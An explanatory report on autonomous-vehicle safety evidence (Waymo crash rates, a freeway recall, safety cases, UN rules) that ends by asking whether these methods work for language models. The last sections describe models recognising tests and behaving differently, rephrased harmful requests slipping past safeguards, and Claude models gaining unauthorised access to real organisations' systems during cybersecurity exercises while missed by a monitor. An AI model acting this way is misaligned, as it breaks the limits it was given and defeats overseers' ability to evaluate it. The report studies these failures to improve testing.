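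Counting crashes regardless of fault, on the other hand, can make Waymo's driving look worse than it is. The Institute found that Waymo's cars run into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026, and found serious mistakes by other drivers in many of them. When Waymo's cars were at fault, they had almost always been too cautious, which is still a failure of the system even if another driver hits the car. One, for example, had stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

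### What can be said about deaths?

Waymo's record includes at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding Tesla struck a stopped, empty Waymo car in San Francisco, according to the website Humanoid Liability. Boing Boing (2025) reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo car in Tempe that September, and less than a second later another vehicle struck the motorcyclist and fled. Waymo's report to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the car's speed as 8 mph. The car was signalling a right turn and giving way to a pedestrian.

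A third death came after the June data, in a city the hub does not yet cover. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). NHTSA's crash database may contain other deaths that did not make the news.

The Institute's data provide a rough human benchmark. Over 222 billion miles, human drivers in the four cities were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is twice the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, partly because a collision between two cars counts once for each driver. At the four-city rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had two, the result is encouraging, but human drivers would have a 6% chance of two or fewer over the same distance. Waymo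 says it has not driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

The failure-free calculation, which requires 275 million miles, assumes no deaths. With two deaths, the classical test against the national rate requires 578 million miles. Both deaths could arguably be excluded because, on the available accounts, neither was caused by the car's own mistakes. But excluding deaths on this basis requires someone to judge fault after each crash, often from the company's own description, and a strange or sudden stop can contribute to a collision without being its legal cause.

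A bigger difficulty is that the software keeps changing. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, and the rest come from earlier versions going back to 2020. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that the cars have become more assertive in city traffic, so the older miles may reflect more timid driving. Waymo replies that recent miles dominate the total and that dividing them up would leave too few in each part for statistical analysis.

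That is true for deaths. If Waymo released new software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles, and a version as deadly as human drivers would have a 69% chance of no fatal crash over that distance. For serious injuries, the fleet is now large enough to check each version separately. A version with the human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles would have only a 5% chance of driving 14 million miles without one, and the fleet covers that distance in less than four weeks. However, this check happens after release, when passengers are already using the software.

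The domain has also changed, as Waymo has added new cities and, more recently, freeways. The hub's human benchmark excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them for a comparison. On freeways, its cars also developed a fault that did not show up in any crash statistic.

### The freeway construction recall

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. On 19 April five more did the same. The roadworks had been planned, but the cars did not recognise the closures, according to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA.

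Waymo's safety committee for cars in service began meeting the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures to help the cars detect closures and respond to them better. The problem returned in a different form a month later, on 18 May, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In some cases the software may not have recognised the construction zone. In others it prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of the zone.

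The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes. Waymo's safety board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on 8 June to recall all 3,871 driving systems capable of driverless freeway operation. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) acknowledged the recall on 17 June and described the remedy as still under development, although Waymo dates the first software updates to 16 June.

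The new software is better at recognising freeway construction zones and gives them more priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when the car may be in a zone, so that a mistake is less dangerous. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks in advance and let remote assistants do more if a car still enters a zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and every affected car had the new software by 29 June.

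The filing mentions no collision, so these 13 events did not add to Waymo's crash rate. They were also not independent. Twelve happened on two days, presumably because cars with the same software met the same roadworks. A human driver who misreads a closure usually makes that mistake alone, but every robotaxi that reaches the same closure can repeat it until somebody intervenes.

An example with invented figures shows how little a fault like this affects the average. A fleet drives 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in early 2026. It meets 20 closed freeway lanes a week and drives into 10 of them, and one in 200 of these entries ends in a serious injury. That adds one serious crash every 20 weeks, or 0.0125 per million miles. Waymo's rate would roughly double, from 0.011 to 0.024, but would still be 89% below the human benchmark. Yet the fleet would be driving into half the closed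 lanes it meets, and the people working in those lanes would bear most of the risk.

Counting wrong entries reveals the fault in the first week, whereas the first serious crash would take 20 weeks on average. Waymo seems to have found the Phoenix problem by reviewing such entries. It discovered that its first restrictions had not covered lanes closed with cones only after a second cluster of failures.

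### Other operators

Only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate crash rates like these. American companies have to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, but not the miles those vehicles drive. Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo release very limited mileage figures or none.

The Institute counted 41 crashes that a person might have reported to the police involving driverless cars run by Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless service in October 2023. If Cruise had driven 5 million miles, its crash rate would be about twice the human average of 4.06 per million miles, but if it had driven 20 million, its rate would be about half that average. The Institute also counted 10 such crashes for Amazon's Zoox, including those with a safety driver on board. It could not calculate a rate for either company.

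Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised operation. They also want one clear record for each crash, after reducing 1,692 overlapping reports to 977 incidents by hand. NHTSA's June 2025 change to its reporting rules solved part of the problem by excusing companies from reporting many minor incidents. But Waymo notes that the change created another problem, because a company must still report a minor crash if its car hit something, though often not if another vehicle hit its car. Nobody collects data on human drivers' crashes under such a rule, so Waymo has stopped comparing property-damage crashes.

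## How is the evidence combined into a safety case, and what do regulators require?

Before release, the maker of a robotaxi has test scores, simulated crash rates, driving records and perhaps a few mathematical proofs. No single item shows that the car is safe enough. Engineers combine this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Standards and regulations for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require one, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

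### A small safety case

Suppose the maker of the imaginary robotaxi wants to claim that, within its ODD, the car will have at most 0.1 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about half of Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21. The maker supports this top claim with five sub-claims, whose figures are also invented for this example.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption that would bring it down |
|---|---|---|
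| Domain: the car stays inside its ODD, or notices that it has left and stops safely | Logs of boundary crossings, tests of the monitors | The sensors can detect every excluded condition, including deep water |
| Coverage: the tests include every type of situation that matters | Scenario list, share of combinations tested, rate at which new types still appear | The types separate situations that call for different driving |
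| Component performance: the detector loses a pedestrian ahead for more than half a second in at most one encounter in 100,000 | Video tests scored by pedestrian | The tracking software can bridge half a second |
| Test statistics: the serious-crash rate is below the limit | Three million supervised miles without a serious crash, plus simulation | The miles resemble real use, the software is unchanged and the simulator is accurate |
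| Monitoring: the maker will find and correct new dangers quickly | Records of how soon it found earlier faults | A fault shows up in something the maker counts before it hurts anyone |

Three million miles without a serious crash support an upper limit of one per million miles, ten times the rate in the top claim. Showing the claimed rate of 0.1 per million miles directly would take 30 million miles. The maker has to close this gap with simulation and component tests, but nobody has checked either against crashes this rare, so relying on them is a judgement. The maker can limit the damage from a wrong judgement by releasing the fleet for a limited distance, such as 500,000 miles, before the next review. Even at the upper limit, the fleet would then have half a serious crash on average before that review.

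The last column matters most when something changes. Suppose an update makes the tracking software drop a pedestrian after 0.3 seconds without a detection. The detector's test results are as valid as before, but the top claim no longer follows from them. Engineers are much more likely to notice this if the safety case states that the detector's limit depends on the tracker. They often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions.

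### Standards and methods for learned components

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for the part of the safety case that concerns a learned component. Engineers start from the system's safety requirements for the component and translate them into requirements on the model. They then justify the data and the training, verify the model on inputs it has not seen, and check that it still meets its requirements once integrated into the system. At each of the six stages they fill in a template argument. For the data, they must argue that the examples resemble conditions in the operating environment, cover those conditions completely, are labelled accurately and include enough cases of each class.

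*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the full AMLAS process to the learned part of a pedestrian emergency brake and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence. But every AMLAS argument assumes that the system-level analysis has found the right requirements. Uber could have built a complete AMLAS case for a learned path predictor from a specification that left out jaywalkers. The component's safety case therefore has to be part of a safety case for the whole car.

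UL 4600, a standard for products that operate without human supervision, covers that wider case. It sets out subjects that the developer's argument has to address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and how the vehicle deals with people who are not driving it. The third edition added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023)). The standard contains no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, as UL points out, so two companies can follow it and accept very different crash rates.

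ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which addresses faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448, which addresses hazards that arise without any fault. An engineer using it has to consider harm from a model whose outputs are not good enough, as well as harm from broken hardware or mistakes in development.

### Dividing a risk target

At some point engineers have to turn a limit on crashes into a requirement that a model can pass or fail. Paterson and colleagues work through this for stop signs. They start from the number of signs a careful and competent driver might miss per 1,000 miles and divide it by the number of signs the car will meet. This gives the permitted chance of missing a single sign. The detector sees each sign in many frames, so they convert that chance into a share of frames. They arrive at three requirements:

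- The detector finds a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames.
- It reports a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The division is fragile, as an example with invented numbers for the steps in between shows. Suppose the car is allowed to miss one sign per 10,000 miles and meets 5,000 signs in that distance, so it may miss one in 5,000. At 45 mph it needs about 60 metres to stop. If a sign comes into range at 80 metres, the car has 20 metres, or ten frames, to find it. The software accepts a sign after three detections.

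A detector that misses 5% of frames independently meets the 95% requirement and fails to get three detections for about one sign in 600 million. A detector that misses the same 5% of signs in every frame, perhaps because they are dirty, also meets the requirement, but it fails for one sign in 20, which is 250 times the permitted rate.

The limit on false reports also depends on the rest of the car. At 10 frames a second, a false report in 1% of frames adds up to 360 an hour, so the software that receives these reports has to filter out nearly all of them.

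More is lost in the next translation, where the example replaces all three requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The detector must meet this threshold across four levels of rain, four of fog, and several each of glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which make 1,728 combinations. But a detector that finds 91% of the signs, with accurate boxes and no false alarms, scores about 0.91, so it would meet the model requirement but fail the 95% requirement that the score was supposed to represent. Paterson and colleagues do tell engineers to show that the threshold guarantees the original requirements, and an engineer who tried to do so here would find that it doesn't.

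Dividing a target among components is no easier. A maker might allot half of the serious crashes its target permits to perception and half to planning. Waymo's school-bus fault, which arose from an interaction between new predictions and older features, would not fit clearly into either share. Engineers can reserve part of the target for such interactions, but they have hardly any data for deciding how much. The shares are still of some use because they give each team a provisional limit, which engineers can tighten or relax after testing the whole car.

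### How Waymo decides on a release

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it releases a new version.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Likelihood and worst plausible severity of each hazard, and whether engineers have dealt with those above a set risk |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
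| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks, and the risk from those that have not |
| Collision avoidance | Results in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles by severity, from real and simulated events, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
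| Traffic rules | Scenario tests and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity situations | Coverage of foreseeable dangerous scenarios, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve serious open issues on time |
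| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the power to suspend it |

The specialist in charge of each method reports on the new version. A steering committee of senior managers then makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides whether to approve it. The board also decides in which conditions and cities to release the version, how gradually, and for how many miles. For example, it can approve a version for clear weather but not for dense fog.

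Waymo weighs the results by judgement because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine risks from so many sources into one figure. No criterion formally outranks another, although single events have blocked releases.

Combining averages with specific tests makes sense, because a fleet can beat human drivers on average and still drive into half the closed freeway lanes it meets. Only a limit for that scenario would stop its release. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) also recommends this combination, with one set of limits for the fleet's overall performance and another for particular scenarios.

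Waymo publishes the criteria but not the targets, so an outsider cannot tell by how much a version passed or what would have made it fail. The software behind the school-bus violations presumably passed this review, even though the review covers traffic rules.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several other companies, found no generally effective way to set acceptance criteria or argue for safety. The companies' hardest problem was deciding when they had enough evidence.

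### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions with largely the same technical content. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can turn into national law. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries, including EU members and Japan, that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

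Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object in a treaty notice of 30 July, and the regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, however, reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month.

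Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the January draft of the global regulation. Under the draft, a manufacturer must run a safety management system, with documented processes for managing safety from development until after release and regular internal and external audits. It must also submit a safety case showing that the car is free of unreasonable risk. The description of the operational design domain (ODD) must cover geographic limits, roads, weather, light and other traffic.

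The manufacturer tests the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. It has to show that its simulation tools are credible, and the authority judges whether they suit their purpose. A proposal of 10 June would also require every manufacturer to document what each simulation tool covers and its limits (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). The authority can demand demonstrations or more tests. Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer has to monitor them and investigate and report safety-relevant events, and each car needs a data recorder.

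The rules exclude systems that keep modifying themselves in use, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. An authority therefore always has a fixed version to assess.

To assess coverage, the authority audits the manufacturer's scenario analysis and checks that it includes reasonably foreseeable conditions. Inside Global Tech mentions no required coverage percentage. As under EASA's guidance for aviation, the manufacturer and the assessor decide how finely to divide the conditions, which is the hardest choice. Monitoring in service is the main way to detect hazards that nobody could reasonably foresee.

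Sidley finds no quantitative performance requirements in the draft, which states, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The general standard is that the car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. That is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, but nobody has measured how often competent and careful drivers crash. If they caused half as many deaths per mile as the average driver, the failure-free test distance would double to 550 million miles.

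Regulators are still working out much of the detail. In October 2026 Britain listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching instructions for assessors, and Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own rules, because investigators may struggle to find the cause of a failure (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Working groups plan at least two rounds of amendments.

### The United States, the EU and China

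American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which do not explicitly address driverless systems. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) therefore describes the states as the main authorities over driverless cars on public roads. NHTSA can still investigate faults after release, as it did with Waymo's school-bus violations.

The US took part in writing the UN template but does not have to adopt it. Sidley considers adoption very unlikely, partly because federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, while a safety case leaves much to argument. In July 2026 NHTSA instead began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and on verification and validation. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs). The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026,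 would widen NHTSA's authority and replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

The EU has had binding rules for fully automated vehicles since *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). A manufacturer needs approval before selling such a vehicle, and must both pass tests and supply evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), the acceptance criteria must be specific to the system's operational design domain (ODD) and use human driving as the baseline.

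The 2022 text gives one example figure, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. This is less than half the rate for American drivers, assuming an average speed of 25 mph. Demonstrating it by testing would take 30 million failure-free hours, or 750 million miles at that speed, so a manufacturer that adopts the figure still needs other evidence to support it.

China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later (GlobalAutoRegs). At a UN meeting in January, China's representative said the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)).

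### Objections to safety cases

People who argue that a product is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the danger.

Waymo tries to reduce this bias by having one team write the safety case and others run the tests. A further reviewer looks for bias, but all of these people work for Waymo. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles based on Assurance* (2025) applies another remedy, Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method. Its users have to record and answer defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong.

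They also use confirmation theory, which measures how strongly evidence favours a claim over its denial. In the robotaxi example, a car that meets the limit of 0.1 serious crashes per million miles has a 90% chance of driving a million miles without one. A car at the human rate of 0.21 has an 81% chance, so a clean record over that distance is almost no evidence for the claim. Over 30 million miles the chances are 5% and 0.2%, so a clean record favours the claim by a factor of 27.

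Putting a number on confidence in the whole argument is more doubtful. If assessors are 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims, and their doubts are unrelated, they can be 77% sure of all five. If the doubts overlap completely, the figure is 95%. Splitting each sub-claim into two, with 95% for each half, lowers the 77% to 60%, even though the argument has only become more detailed. The inputs are also of different kinds, because the 95% for test statistics is calculated while the 95% for the scenario list is somebody's opinion. Such numbers are a poor basis for approving a car, though they can help assessors see which doubt matters most.

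Assessors also depend on data that the developer collected and selected. An authority can run its own track tests, but not enough of them to measure the rate of a rare failure. If it repeats 50 randomly chosen simulated scenarios on a track and every result matches the simulator's prediction, it can be 95% confident that the simulator is wrong in fewer than 6% of such scenarios. Such a test would expose a badly inaccurate simulator but could not confirm a failure rate of one in a million.

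Reports from outside the company give assessors another check after release, as in the school-bus case. An authority that routinely collects police citations, complaints from cities and accounts from road workers can compare them with the manufacturer's reports and ask about any missing events.

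## Do these methods work for general-purpose AI models?

A robotaxi only has to drive, but a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, responds to whatever people type. A software agent built on such a model can also run programs and use other computers. The methods for testing cars and aircraft require a bounded domain, a known operational profile (how often each condition occurs in use), failures that testers can recognise, and behaviour that is the same in tests as in use. A language model can nearly meet these requirements if its task is narrow enough.

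Suppose an insurer uses a general-purpose model to sort incoming letters among 12 departments. A hand-written program accepts only the 12 department names and passes any other output to a clerk. If staff check where the model sends 3,000 letters chosen at random from last month's post and find no serious mistakes, they can be 95% confident that it makes a serious mistake in fewer than one letter in 1,000. The insurer's post defines both the operating domain and the operational profile, a clerk can recognise a misdirected letter, and the test letters are real, so they look like any others. The result holds until the supplier changes the model or the post changes.

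If the insurer offered the same model to the public as a chatbot, each of these conditions would become doubtful.

### A domain for each application

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes writing a separate operational design domain for each application of a general model. Khlaaf argues that without one, the model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. A company that uses one model for both medical advice and advertising would need two risk assessments, because even a hazard that appears in both may have different causes and consequences in each.

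Khlaaf's ODD has five main categories: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at stake. Later work, such as *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems*, applies the ODD concept to systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk.

These categories help engineers look for hazards, but most cannot be measured on a scale, as rainfall can in millimetres per hour. Engineers therefore cannot easily calculate what share of the domain they have tested, or build a simple monitor that detects when the model has left it.

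### Inputs that people choose

Users can take a chatbot outside its ODD because they can type anything, whereas a robotaxi's passengers cannot change the weather. The developer can add a filter that rejects questions outside the ODD, but the filter is usually another learned component, and an attacker can keep rephrasing a question until one version gets through. A sender can also write a letter designed to mislead the letter sorter, but at worst that letter reaches the wrong department.

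Even innocent rephrasing can greatly change the result. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. When they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%. Any practical list of scenarios would treat both versions as the same scenario, so a test of one would count as covering the other.

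The operational profile is also unstable because people react to the model's weaknesses, whereas rain does not become more frequent when driverless cars handle it badly. Suppose one question in 10 million gets a harmful answer. If somebody publishes a question that gets such an answer, and people ask it until it makes up one in 10,000 of all questions, the failure rate rises a thousandfold although the model has not changed.

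### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

A chatbot that answers a billion questions a day would give 1,000 harmful answers a day if it failed once in a million. Evaluation sets typically contain only hundreds or thousands of questions, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate failure rates too low to observe directly.

In an early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two ways to estimate how likely small models are to produce a rare output when inputs come from a precisely specified distribution. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, while the other method extrapolates from the model's internal values. Both beat plain random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

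Parulekar and Liu point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that this comparison included a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody knows in real use. They tested models with one, two and four layers on outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Without the correction, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. The extrapolation method avoided zeros, but its estimates tended to be too high.

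They also tried splitting, the staged method that testers use for simulated crashes. It did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older extrapolation method did best because it tends to overestimate. The true probabilities were themselves estimated from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which the rarest outputs occurred only about four times.

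These experiments tested only a single next word, which the model always chose in the same way. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so they can answer the same question safely one time and harmfully another. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When the model always picked the likeliest next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it chose words partly at random and the researchers collected 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

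Collecting 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling, altering the model's internal numerical values to make harmful answers more common. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the results of plain sampling.

### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how risky the worst question in a large deployment will be from a much smaller test. For each test question they measure the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it into a score,

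*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to extrapolate from near misses to crashes, suggests that for high scores

ln *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*,

where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of questions that score above *ψ*. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The highest score among *n* questions should be near the point where *S* is 1/*n*, which is

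*ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a *p* of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a *p* of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and if the trend follows a straight line, it halves again each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The forecast is then 10⁻², or 1%, for the riskiest of 10,000 questions and about 10⁻¹, or 10%, for the riskiest of 100,000. A test of 1,000 questions with one answer each would almost certainly have shown no failures.

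The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, generated questions asking for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

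For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful text, because this takes little compute. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts of whether any question would have a *p* above 50% were correct.

They also predicted how often a model would choose a power-seeking or similar option in multiple-choice questions under different developer instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no instruction in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

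### When a kind of question is missing

The forecast assumes that the test questions and the questions asked in deployment come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past questions or a small trial release can supply test questions that meet this assumption, but they did not study attackers who adapt. They also checked deployments only up to 1,000 times the size of the test.

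Even a true random sample may be too small to include a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, demonstrate this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none, in which case the line describes only the milder attacks. Extrapolating from near misses to crashes has the same weakness.

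The problem also occurs outside artificial games. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

They therefore propose training the model until the forecast fits. In the password game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the highest probability of a leak. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model can learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its answer. They found no sign of this in 8,064 longer answers from each trained model they checked, but they trained only fairly small models, of up to 8 billion parameters.

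Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts for unseen questions, but their test was easier. They randomly assigned 30% of the reworded requests to making the forecast and 70% to checking it. Each request had 25 rewordings, so almost every request in the second group also appeared in the first in different words. The result does not show that the method can predict the answers to a new kind of request.

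### Recognising a failure

Harmful answers are harder to detect than crashes because someone has to judge each answer. When there are millions of answers, the judge is usually another language model. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful, and the judge catches every one of them but also flags one harmless answer in 10,000. Among 100 million answers, it flags about 10,100, but only 100 are harmful. The measured failure rate is therefore about 100 times the true rate, unless people check all the flagged answers.

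Missed failures cause the opposite error and are harder to correct, because nobody reviews the answers the judge has passed. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable model could behave harmfully in ways a judge does not detect.

### Models that recognise a test

A pedestrian detector gives the same output for the same image on a test track and in a city. Language models, however, can pick up signs that a situation is artificial, such as an invented company, and may behave differently because of them.

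Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 200 real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. It would misbehave in only one test in 4,000, so 3,000 tests would have a 47% chance of showing no failures. If the testers saw none, they would report with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, although the real rate is five times that. Running more tests would only bring their estimate closer to one in 4,000.

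Testers could correct the estimate if they knew how often the model recognises a test. The model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it is being tested, but it can also recognise a test without writing so. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a document describing the model's tests) that the model recognised tests at significant rates and did not always put this into words.

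Good results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested, although recognition does not prove that the model behaves differently in use. In a test OpenAI built from an earlier security incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the permitted scope 48% of the time and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, or it may be better at recognising such tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and readers should consider this result alongside the findings on test recognition.

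The insurer avoids most of this problem by testing with real letters. Chatbot developers can similarly replay real conversations. For an agent, a replay has the same weakness as a recorded drive, because the other computers in the recording do not respond to what the new version does.

### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

The opposite mistake, treating a real situation as a test, can be more immediately dangerous. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises had left the models connected to the internet.

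In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search of about 141,000 records had missed. A search of 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

The exercises' operating domain was an isolated network, but nothing stopped the exercises when they left it. Once they had left, the models' written instructions were false and the tests had real victims. Four of the seven runs involved attacked the same target, so these failures were not independent, like those of the Waymo cars that drove into the same roadworks.

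Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were not, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote. When its researchers reran part of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

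Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted this behaviour, and had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30%. These rates may not apply outside the test, because the newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

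The failure was also hard to recognise. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

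Correct network settings would not have prevented every such case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

### What carries over

For the letter sorter, engineers can use most of the methods developed for cars. They can test combinations of letter type, language and scan quality, weight the results by how often each combination occurs in the actual post, and compare two versions of the model on each letter. Whichever model they use, they can also keep the hand-coded program that accepts only 12 possible answers.

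For open-ended use, engineers have no established way to measure coverage or to obtain an operational profile that stays valid when attackers adapt. They therefore cannot calculate a confidence bound on the overall failure rate with the same meaning as the bound for the letter sorter. Anthropic says that building tests that give a representative picture of a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem.

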